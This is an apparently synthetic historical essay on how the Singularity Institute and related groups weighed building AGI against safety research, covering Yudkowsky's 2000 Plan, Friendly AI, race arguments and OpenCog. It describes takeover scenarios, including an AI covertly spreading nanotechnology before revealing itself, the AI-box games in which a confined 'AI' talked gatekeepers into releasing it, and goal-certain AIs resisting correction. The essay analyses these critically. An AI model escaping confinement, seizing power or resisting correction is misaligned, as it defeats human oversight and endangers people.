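# How the first organisations worried about superintelligence combined building AI with safety research

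## The choice between building AI and making it safe

From 2000 onward, a few small organisations took seriously the idea that artificial intelligence would one day far surpass human beings, and that this could go enormously well or end the human species. They could do or fund two broad kinds of work. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the researcher's motive. Safety work is technical research meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophe. Its few practitioners in the 2000s called it "Friendly AI" research, and most people now call it alignment. The organisations mixed the two in very different proportions. Some set out to build the first general AI themselves, some paid others to try, and some came to think that nobody should build one until a theory of safety existed.

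### From general AI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Most AI has been narrow by comparison. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss (2002) points out that Deep Blue would not have become champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. For Voss, general intelligence is the ability to learn, in principle, anything, rather than any particular set of skills. On that view, even a large collection of excellent narrow programs is not AGI.

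A superintelligence goes well beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes that this definition deliberately leaves open how anyone would build one. The usual argument for expecting a superintelligence to follow AGI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every person at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

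Good's machine starts out above the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, thought the loop could start lower. In *Re: AI* (1999), a message to an online mailing list, he explained his term "seed AI", which means a program that understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and its whole architecture. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery). This approach is attractive to a small group because they would only have to write a program that could improve itself to the human level.

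The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013) lists seed AI as one of several routes to AI, alongside imitating the brain with neural networks or evolutionary algorithms and approximating a formal model of perfect intelligence. Neural networks produced the great advances after 2012.

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for people to intervene. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, put the time at "days or hours". A few weeks later, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), he defined it without a time limit, as the start of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past the human level. Any safety work therefore has to be finished before this process starts, and the programmers might not recognise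 when it does. Yudkowsky believed he knew of abilities that would be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, since an AI has many advantages that people lack. So a careful designer had to allow for a takeoff starting before the system had anything like human skills.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people and stay so as it changes itself. He argued that a safeguard could not depend on the AI remaining limited or believing something false, because a self-improving system would outgrow both conditions. He also argued that a cautious designer should assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how those goals might go wrong without any malice. People mistakenly give a superintelligence a subgoal as its ultimate goal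 and tell it to solve a mathematical problem. It converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

### Why one project might decide the future

If a takeoff lasts days, a project that reaches it a few months before its nearest rival has effectively won, because its system will be superintelligent while the rival is still debugging. Yudkowsky thought such a system could quickly turn intelligence into physical power. For example, an AI that solved protein folding could design proteins, order custom DNA from commercial laboratories, and have working nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories delivered. This reasoning led to the claim, quoted by Burden and colleagues, that the first self-modifying AI beyond the human level would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Whoever wrote that system's goals, possibly a handful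 of programmers, would decide much of what happened to everyone else.

This argument depends almost entirely on speed. If the takeoff lasted decades, rivals would catch up, governments would notice, and people would have time to correct their mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the hard takeoff on similar grounds in a long exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. The protein example also looks weaker now. AI has since become much better at predicting how proteins fold, and this hasn't suddenly led to nanotechnology, though predicting the shapes of natural proteins is easier than designing new molecular machines.

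In 2000 the people who found the argument convincing met mostly on online mailing lists. They were transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Their first list was the Extropians list, followed by a Singularitarian list and then one called SL4. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Singularitarian list to March 1999 and SL4 to February 2000. Academic and commercial AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and few respectable scientists took seriously the idea of a coming singularity, the moment when intelligence greater than human arrives. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two of its best-known proponents at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". General AI research had almost no funding, and research on its safety had even less. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly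 than about risks of human extinction.

### The four options

Such a group could build AGI itself. The usual case for this, the race argument, is that someone will build AGI anyway, so careful people should be among the first. The argument works only if being careful does not slow them down too much, and Yudkowsky was optimistic that it would not. He expected even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so that differences in funding and talent would far outweigh any delay.

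He made one exception. With vastly more computing power than AI strictly needed, a project could let a process like evolution find a design that no programmer understood. Friendliness would then be harder and take more of the effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that world, but not a hundred. Modern AI looks closer to the exception than to the rule, because it relies more on training with enormous amounts of computation than on anyone's understanding of the finished system. A plainer objection to the race argument is that each careful entrant adds another competitor.

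A group with some money but few programmers could fund or advise other builders. This is cheaper than building AI itself, and it reaches projects that would go ahead regardless. But money for an AGI project funds capability research whatever the donor intended, and advice works only on people who understand it. Yudkowsky compared safety to modular programming, which means writing code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who understand the idea can learn to do it well, but those who are forced to do it without understanding it will probably write code that only looks modular. He was arguing against laws, but the argument applies equally to conditions set by a donor.

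The third option is to work on safety theory and not build AI. The strictest version is safety before building, which holds that no AGI should be built until the theory of making it safe is solved. A group that takes this option adds little or nothing to the race, but it takes the risk that the theory won't be ready in time, or that whoever does build AGI won't use it. A theorist who does not know what the first AGI will look like may also solve the wrong problem. People who worry strongly about this tend to prefer safety alongside building, in which researchers develop AGI and make the emerging design safe as it takes shape. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that programmers could put most of the structure of Friendliness into a fairly early system, well before it knew much about the world.

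Last, the group could try to slow or stop the field. Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, had called in *Wired* magazine in 2000 for humanity to relinquish AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky objected to the word "we" in Joy's proposal. The world had not given up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses, and he saw no reason to think it would give up computers. He argued that a partial ban would give the lead to states or groups that cared less about safety. He also doubted that regulation would help. He expected legislators to demand unbreakable rules for robots, like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, because such rules sound safe, and he trusted the researchers at the leading projects to understand the problem better than any committee would. His argument relied heavily on that last assumption, and he had no evidence for it, only the belief that the smartest people would be in the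 lead.

His more interesting objection was that delay makes matters worse. He argued that the intelligence needed to create AI is far above the human level but falls slowly as computers improve, and that AI arrives when the requirement falls to the level of the most capable current project. A longer wait therefore lets less able people build an AI, until a lone hacker can do it in a basement. But better hardware does not reduce the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness.

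Burden and colleagues report that from about 2012 the computation used to train leading systems grew far faster than Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power per chip. The leading projects have needed ever larger installations, which are much easier for a government to find than a small project in a basement. In 2023 MIRI adopted the fourth option and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Some of its leaders favoured enhancing human intelligence in the meantime.

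Yudkowsky's own policy, which he called "selective support", combined the first three options: start a Friendly AI project, persuade other projects to adopt the ideas, and spread the theory as widely as possible. He thought even a little support for a technology does some good, while a ban does nothing until its advocates have enough political power to pass it.

### Differential technological development

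Bostrom named a related policy "differential technological development", and the name stuck. It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He argued that if a technology has large commercial value and needs no rare materials or conspicuous factories, some country or company will probably develop it despite a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation would be fatal if the technology were a self-replicating machine that could consume the biosphere. People can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, that means pushing ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

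Applied to AI, the principle gives conflicting answers about whether to hurry. Bostrom counted superintelligence among the protective technologies. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He concluded that superintelligence should come early, as Yudkowsky had the year before by nearly the same reasoning. Within AI, however, capability is the dangerous technology and safety is the protective one, so the principle implies that safety should come first and capability, if anything, should wait.

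The policy also assumes that people can tell the two kinds of knowledge apart. Vaccines and weapons are fairly easy to distinguish, but even there Bostrom reported a bad case. Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal, and the method was soon published openly. In AI the two kinds overlap much more. Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way for a seed AI to check, before it replaces part of its own code, what the new version will do. This is clearly safety work, since it lets the system reject any change that would corrupt its goals. But the same check also makes self-improvement work, because it lets the system reject changes that would make it less intelligent or crash it. Most random changes to its code would do harm, so a seed AI with a good check could make a thousand bold revisions where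 it would otherwise have risked ten.

Whether such a discovery helps on balance depends on how much it speeds up AGI and how much it speeds up safety theory. Say AGI is twenty years away and an adequate safety theory twenty-five, so the theory will be five years late. A result that saves three years on the theory and one on AGI cuts the delay to three years, and the world is better off even though AGI comes sooner. If it saves three years on the theory and four on AGI, the delay grows to six. Nobody doing the research can know these numbers beforehand, and people who enjoy building things have an obvious reason to choose estimates that justify building.

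Bostrom wrote in his paper that an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it. In that case it is welcome because it adds to that country's lead. Applied to projects instead of countries, this is the race argument again. Any group that considers itself responsible could use it to justify going ahead, and almost every group probably considers itself responsible.

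A careful group could try to avoid the choice by using its discoveries itself and keeping them secret. But outsiders cannot find the mistakes in unpublished work, and a safety theory does no good if someone else builds the first AGI without having read it. Yudkowsky's policy in 2001 was to spread the theory. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its research private by default, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

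## The Singularity Institute's plan to build the first superintelligence, 1999–2003

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, who was twenty, sent the transhumanist mailing lists a plan for creating a superintelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the software, organisation and money he thought this would take. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates, which he did not consider the most likely, because he thought AI had to arrive by then to come before more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology.

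### An industry that would end in a seed AI

Yudkowsky did not think any single project had the resources to program a mind. He thought a team working alone would use up its resources debugging a few simple algorithms and the tools to go with them. He therefore proposed to develop the core of the AI, which he called Aicore, as open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers had built the Linux operating system this way, and he hoped that each brilliant idea would attract more programmers instead of using up more of the budget.

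Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning, prediction and working out causes. Other programmers would write modules for particular subjects. A company that wanted to analyse its cash flow, for example, would write a module describing how cash moves through a business, and Aicore would do the reasoning. The model for Aicore was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found new solutions in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the only real attempt at an artificial mind so far, and he expected at least to match it.

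The next step was to give companies a reason to use and improve the system. Earlier AI businesses had promised to replace human experts and disappointed their investors. Yudkowsky instead proposed a tool for programmers, which would begin by finding bugs and later help design whole programs. By his figure, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would pay for a lot of AI development. The work would also give the AI practice on source code, which is what it was made of. Programming later became one of the main commercial uses of AI, although the systems that do it are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of existing code rather than from knowledge written in by hand.

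Yudkowsky also wanted a new programming language, Flare, which would store both programs and data in XML, a text format that is easy to annotate. An AI could then record the purpose of each part of a program beside the code and reason about it, whereas in an ordinary program that purpose exists mostly in the programmer's head. He expected such AIs to learn to translate any program into Flare and then into fast machine code. At that point they could also read and optimise their own code.

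Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough for a takeoff, because a program can become very efficient without new ideas. The last stage was a separate research project called Elisson. Its researchers would take the best version of Aicore, explain to it every part of its design and the reasons behind them, and give it the goal of thinking better. When Elisson showed real creativity and began to reach the limits of its hardware, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars. In August 1999 Yudkowsky had still imagined running the AI on a worldwide network of computers, but he dropped that idea because a public network would be an easy target for regulators and protesters.

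After that, he expected the AI to use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days. Its tiny machines would then spread secretly around the world, and the AI would reveal itself only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The plan for avoiding a nanotechnological war therefore depended on the institute's AI developing nanotechnology first.

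Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to make the decisions about the AI's goals. He dreaded a board of directors that would lose its nerve at the last moment or demand something like Asimov's laws. He also rejected a vote, even among supporters, because he thought that treating the AI's goals as a political question would invite everyone else to interfere. To protect the engineers from a bad board, he proposed open code, published accounts, and contracts that would let the staff leave together and start a new institute. These measures would not help if the engineers themselves were mistaken. He accepted that risk because he thought that people who understood the AI intimately were unlikely to do anything obviously suicidal.

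The Plan did contain some safety work. The second version of Aicore would have a simple goal system in case of an unexpected takeoff, and the third would have almost all the precautions of a finished AI. But Yudkowsky said little about how to design either.

### Staff and money

Yudkowsky planned the institute's growth around funding rather than dates. He warned that even the orders of magnitude of his figures were guesses, because he had found very little information about what nonprofits cost to run.

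| Stage | Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000–12,000 | Legal work, charitable status and a board |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers: one on Flare, and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Teams of developers, writers, a paid evangelist, offices, and perhaps a minimal start on Elisson |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Elisson at full speed, research in cognitive science, mass publicity and a small nanotechnology laboratory |

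He guessed that the institute needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He compared this with the $404,000 that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, had spent in 1997. He knew of at least three possible part-time volunteers, but expected to have to cut his own hours soon if no money came. He ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the code private, which would mean having ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He hoped instead that Silicon Valley millionaires would make the Singularity their favourite charity.

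The timetable was just as uncertain. Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version of the Flare programming language within a year of starting and to have an AI that "does something cool" in two or three. He did not expect many users for at least four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. That left six years for the rest of the plan, including building the mind itself.

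### The race against nanotechnology

The institute was in a hurry because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to war. He thought it would produce terrible weapons that lacked the features of nuclear weapons that had helped to prevent a nuclear war. He pictured governments and companies racing to develop them and using them immediately for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to steal them. He thought this would probably kill most people, and possibly everyone.

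In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30 percent. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence, and he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. At best, Elisson might succeed in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. In the Plan he gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. At the current pace, superintelligence would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. He thought money could close that gap, since AI research was relatively easy to speed up. He did not think it could do the same for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), because he did not expect that until 2040.

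The forecast was wrong. There has been no nanotechnological war, and nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machines it required, while AI has advanced enormously. This alone does not make the decision foolish, since preparing for a disaster that never comes can be sensible. The bigger weakness is that he settled on such a high probability even though he admitted in the Plan that he found the descent into chaos difficult to picture and could not find an account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage of its development.

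Lyle Burkhead, another member of the Extropians list, wrote that people who argued over such dates were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1 percent chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why it couldn't be 10, 70 or 95 percent. He said that no mysterious force protects people from their own mistakes. This is a good answer to someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer 70 percent to 1 percent, and the hurry made sense only if the probability was high.

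A member who signed as den Otter believed in the danger but drew the opposite conclusion, that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until they could become superhuman themselves. Yudkowsky thought there was no time for this. He added that AI minds might turn out no more hostile than uploaded human minds, and concluded, "I really don't think we can afford to be choosy." He also saw practically no chance that some people would become superhuman while the rest died, because he thought anyone who was still the same person afterwards would not kill everyone else.

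In the Plan, Yudkowsky defined success broadly, as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure narrowly, as the end of all intelligent life in the solar system. Taken literally, this definition of failure would not include an AI that killed every human, although Yudkowsky added that billions of deaths would probably be at least a partial failure.

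### The institute abandons most of the Plan

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky declared large parts of the Plan obsolete on 1 September. The institute now intended to have a private research team build a seed AI in three stages, and no longer planned to start an industry or develop its AI in the open. Yudkowsky explained that the second version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, had improved his understanding of the problem, and that a seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the old strategy as a fallback.

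In January he had written that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. By September he thought a single team might manage it. The main change since January was a design on paper. Keeping the code private also weakened his protection against a bad board, since engineers can't leave with code that belongs to their employer. The institute's best guess, published on its website in October, was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding.

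The institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was more specific in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology news site when the institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001. He wrote that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond the human level, and that it was starting to urge other projects to adopt Friendly AI. The institute was therefore combining its own capability research with safety advice to its rivals.

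The capability research that the institute actually organised was Flare, a programming language it formally launched in July 2001 under the developer Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was an odd holdover from the old strategy, since a private team had much less use for a popular programming language. The Plan had put Flare first because it was easier to explain than Aicore and would attract volunteers and credibility, even though the early versions of the AI did not need it. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, which the *Timeline* attributes to technical difficulties and changing priorities.

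### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposed

The institute's safety work produced more writing. In June 2001 Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI*, nearly 280 pages on how to design an AI with good goals. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who later worked with the institute, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe how an AI behaves, and he did not assume that its designers would copy human feelings of friendship. When people asked what a Friendly AI would do, he sometimes spoke of ending involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, but he thought this summary was useful only to other humans. Programmers could not list the right action for every situation, so the AI would have to work it out.

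Yudkowsky imagined a world in which two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes that its own side is safer. He thought a Friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer and send the cars there, rather than adopt either party's rule. He wanted the same approach for deeper moral disagreements. An AI that learned how its programmers arrived at their moral views could correct a view that they had got wrong, ideally even if all of them had got it wrong.

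In this design, the AI therefore treats its current goals as an estimate of what they ought to be. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics". An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected version would no longer pursue them. If it regards its goals as a best guess, it can treat a programmer's objection as new information. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to examine where its goals came from. If one came from a typing error, for example, the AI should recognise that nobody had meant it and discard it.

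He added rules for cases where the AI's reasoning might fail. If the AI concludes that killing someone would do good, that conclusion is much more likely to be wrong than right, so the AI should obey a rule against killing regardless of its reasoning.

All of this depends on the AI caring what its programmers meant. Yudkowsky thought the story of an AI turning the solar system into a computer alarms people only because they already know this is unfriendly. He suggested that if an AI fully understood what people know, its designers might not need to compromise. But an AI could understand that people would object and still not care. Turning that knowledge into a motive is the hard part, and nobody had a tested way to do it.

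Eliezer Yudkowsky also tried to show that confining an AI would not make it safe. In March and July 2002 he played a confined AI in conversations with two volunteer gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Both let him out. Two games with volunteers are weak evidence of how a real laboratory would behave, but they are evidence against the claim that a gatekeeper would never give in.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

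The original hurry came from the belief that a mind much more intelligent than a person would also be much more moral. This idea deserves to be taken seriously. If right and wrong are facts, a superintelligence should be better than people at discovering them, just as it should be better at arithmetic, and some philosophers think that anyone who truly grasps a moral fact must be moved by it. If both claims are true, the fastest route to superintelligence is also a safe one. MIRI reported in 2024 that when Yudkowsky began to study the Friendly AI problem, he concluded that he had been completely wrong about this.

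Intelligence here means skill at finding actions that bring about some outcome, and that outcome could be almost anything. Making a chess program stronger makes it better at winning, but doesn't make it question whether winning is worthwhile. Similarly, a superintelligence might know everything about human morality and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. Very few of the goals it could have would be good for people, so a designer who doesn't know how to give it one of those goals will almost certainly give it some other goal.

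Yudkowsky took several years to accept that his own AI project could be catastrophic. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that even after he saw that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he still believed the Singularity could not go wrong, because the resulting mind would be too smart to be corrupted. By 2001 he regarded Friendliness as a real engineering problem, but he still did not feel that he could fail at it. In late 2002 he considered what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if someone had managed to build them, and realised that they would have been fatal. He had no code close to running, but he refused to take comfort in that because he had fully intended to write and run it.

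He decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. This was embarrassing because he thought people in the field respected only those who had a program or were about to start one. He also gave up the race argument, which he had often used himself. He now thought that projects should be judged against the problem rather than against each other. Even the best project in the world could kill everyone, and he wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve". He adopted the strategy of safety before building, comparing going ahead to stepping on ground that might contain a landmine. However clever the arguments for taking the step, he should have refused until he positively knew that the ground was safe.

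Yudkowsky's old case for speed depended on AI being fairly safe by default as well as on nanotechnology being very dangerous, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose that humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving nanotechnology if AI comes slowly and a 50 percent chance if it comes quickly. If every superintelligence is benevolent, hurrying is clearly right. But if a careful project produces a benevolent AI 90 percent of the time and a hurried one only 50 percent, the slow route gives a 27 percent chance of a good outcome (0.3 × 0.9) and the fast route gives 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). Speed then has no advantage, even though nanotechnology is still extremely dangerous. If the chance of surviving nanotechnology is really 95 percent on the slow route and 97 percent on the fast one, the totals are about 86 and 49 percent, and hurrying is much worse. Apart from the 30 percent, these starting numbers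 are invented.

The landmine comparison leaves out part of the race argument, however, because someone else's step could set off the mine for everybody, including those who stand still. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a similar worry in the comments below the post. Yudkowsky also still worried about time. In a message of 9 December 2002, which another commenter quoted, he welcomed research on enhancing human intelligence but thought it would need at least $100 million a year. Nobody was offering that much money, and computers were still getting faster.

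### Dating the change

Yudkowsky's account is a memoir, written six years later to persuade other AGI researchers to stop as well, so it may make the change look sharper than it was. He dates his private realisation to late 2002, and MIRI says the organisation shifted its focus to safety work in about 2003. Some short histories give 2005, when the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, but by then he had held his new view for more than two years.

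MIRI also wrote in 2024 that the institute originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. This seems to conflict with the word "Friendly" in the original statement of purpose. Timing may partly explain the conflict. American charities file their tax returns after the year they cover, so the institute may not have chosen the wording until 2001, when Yudkowsky was already writing *Creating Friendly AI*.

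The institute did care about friendliness in 2000. That October, it stated on its website that its proposed AI would be friendly to humanity, and that the institute would not exist if its founders believed otherwise. They were confident of a good result and saw no reason to wait for proof. MIRI's summary is therefore right about the hurry, but it oversimplifies the change of mind. By mid-2001 Yudkowsky was already designing the AI's goals with great care, and he still intended to build it as fast as possible. In late 2002 he stopped being willing to build it before he knew that the design would work.

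The institute kept its stated purpose until 2007 and went on looking for people who could one day build the AI. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract them. An executive director joined in March 2004.

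## OpenCog: a safety organisation funds an outside AGI project, 2007–2010

Tyler Emerson joined the Singularity Institute as executive director in 2004. Under him, the institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the investor Peter Thiel became a major donor. In 2007 the institute changed the purpose stated on its tax returns, which had been to create a Friendly AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the new purpose as "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". The institute would also support new research and foster a community of researchers working on both AGI and Friendly AI.

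This wording allowed the institute to pay outsiders for capability research, although Yudkowsky had decided in 2002 that nobody should build an AGI before knowing how to make it safe. In 2007 the institute also made Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, its Director of Research.

Goertzel, a mathematician, had been refining a single AGI design since about 1996. According to his CV (2021), he had been chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company with more than 80 scientists and engineers, and had helped it raise $21 million. From 2001 he ran Novamente, a much smaller firm that sold AI software and consulting to companies and government agencies. He admired Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, but he did not believe that an AGI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone. He later recalled arguing about this first with Emerson and then with Yudkowsky. So when the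 institute decided to fund him, it very probably knew that he rejected its central worry.

### How OpenCog was supposed to work

In *February 2008 Update*, a newsletter to supporters, Emerson (2008) announced that the institute was sponsoring a long-term project called OpenCog. It would give researchers a free, open-source framework for building, sharing and combining AI programs. The project's wiki page, *The Open Cognition Project*, gives the long-term goal as the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", which included developing tools and protocols for safety.

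The centre of the system was the AtomSpace, a database in the computer's working memory that stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Some nodes stood for things a person could name, such as a block or a colour. Others formed as the system learned and could be hard to interpret. A scheduler called the CogServer ran separate algorithms on this shared network. One of them, Probabilistic Logic Networks, drew uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts. Another, MOSES, learned small programs by trying many variants and building on the ones that worked. A separate program, RelEx, turned English sentences into relations that the rest of the system could use.

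Goertzel wanted to use these parts to build an "AGI toddler" that would live in a virtual world or a robot and learn from people. In 2010 he finished a 900-page book on the design, which ended by describing how the toddler would respond to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks". RelEx might parse the request, the logic networks might infer what the person expected, and MOSES might search for a way to stack the blocks that the person would not expect. Goertzel thought that each method had strengths and weaknesses and that the combination could reach general intelligence.

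This made the design hard to test before it was finished. Goertzel estimated in 2010 that about 40 percent of it existed, and warned that 40 percent of a brain does not have 40 percent of a brain's abilities. Customers' needs had also largely determined which parts Novamente wrote. Poor results from the unfinished system therefore gave little evidence of whether the complete one would work, and a potential donor had to rely largely on Goertzel's judgement.

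OpenCog closely resembled Aicore, the open-source project that Yudkowsky had proposed in January 2000 and dropped by September.

In the safety section of his announcement, Emerson said he expected the early software to fall very far short of AGI, so the deeper ethical problems would arise in practice only later. He also reported the view of Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, that a broad community of developers can provide oversight that a small, insular team cannot. Emerson admitted that open code had obvious risks as a system became more intelligent. He was right about the early stages, but a project cannot withdraw its published code when the later stages arrive.

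### One and a half programmers

In January 2008 the institute began paying Gustavo Gama, a full-time systems engineer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer who was finishing a PhD. Goertzel managed the project with David Hart, the institute's Director of Open Source Projects. Novamente contributed staff and a large body of code and designs from the previous seven years.

Google then paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and a sister project, OpenBiomind, through its Summer of Code programme. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) describes four of the students' work. Filip Maric added a faster algorithm to the English parser for finding the best readings of a sentence. Cesar Maracondes worked with Pitt to move the logic networks from Novamente's private code into OpenCog. The other two worked on OpenBiomind, which analysed biological data, so not all of Google's money went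 towards AGI.

Neither Emerson's announcement nor Goertzel's later account says how much the institute spent. It can't have been much, because the institute was small. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's tax returns, found that three donors gave $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's public support. 2008 was the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which the institute spent more than it took in, apparently using up its surplus from 2007. Reinhart urged the institute to itemise its programme spending in more detail.

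The money was small compared with what Goertzel thought he needed. In 2010 he estimated that reasonably fast progress would take 33 people and about $5 million a year in the United States, and he expected that team to produce the AGI toddler in about five years. The institute had paid for less than a twentieth of that team. Shane Legg wanted funders to go further and back several AGI teams.

Even so, the seed money helped to start a project that continued after the institute's support ended. A Hong Kong government fund paid seven programmers from 2010 to 2012 to create video game characters controlled by OpenCog. It later paid for six more to work on toy robots and seven to work on software characters that would help people choose what to watch or read. OpenCog did not produce an AGI, and it had little influence on the neural networks behind modern AI. If it had been close to AGI, the institute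 would have helped to create a danger and then lost any influence over it.

### Two accounts of the arrangement

In his October 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel wrote that the institute and Novamente had seed-funded OpenCog together and that the institute's help had been instrumental in getting it started. He had taken the title of Director of Research, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. People occasionally discussed running all the research together, but nothing came of it, which he considered normal for a small new organisation. The relationship weakened when Michael Vassar took over from Emerson as leader in early 2009. The institute decided that OpenCog was no longer part of its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

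Yudkowsky later described the arrangement more dismissively. He objected when someone called Goertzel a former researcher at the institute. He said Goertzel had never received a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that Emerson had once thought funding one of Goertzel's projects was a good idea, "but that's it". When others found Goertzel's title of Director of Research confusing, Yudkowsky said he was willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part.

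The institute also hoped to look more respectable. An insider later complained that critics had refused to support an organisation that wrote no code, and that OpenCog had not changed their attitude. The same critics had pointed out that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, and appointing a professor as Director of Research had made no difference either.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agree on most of the facts. Both associate the project with Emerson, and the institute's support faded after he left. Goertzel's account also fits with his not having a salary, since the institute's money paid for programmers. Yudkowsky, though, makes the project sound more like a private whim than it was. Emerson may have had the idea, but it became the institute's policy. The institute announced the project at the top of its newsletter, and OpenCog listed the institute as a founding sponsor and a major source of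 funds. Goertzel still spoke as the institute's Director of Research at the Singularity Summit in October 2009.

In 2010 the institute changed its stated purpose again, to developing "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It now wanted to foster a research community focused on safe AGI, rather than on AGI and safety as two subjects. The change was incomplete, because in April 2011 the Singularity Institute still promised on its website, in *Research Areas* (2011), to make AGI design and engineering the central focus of a second phase of research.

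### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his essay because many supporters of the institute had commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One told him that building an AGI without being completely sure of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Behind these comments he saw what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, will very probably lead to the involuntary end of the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he did not think this was likely. He had never found a clear argument for the belief, so he assembled one from four premises.

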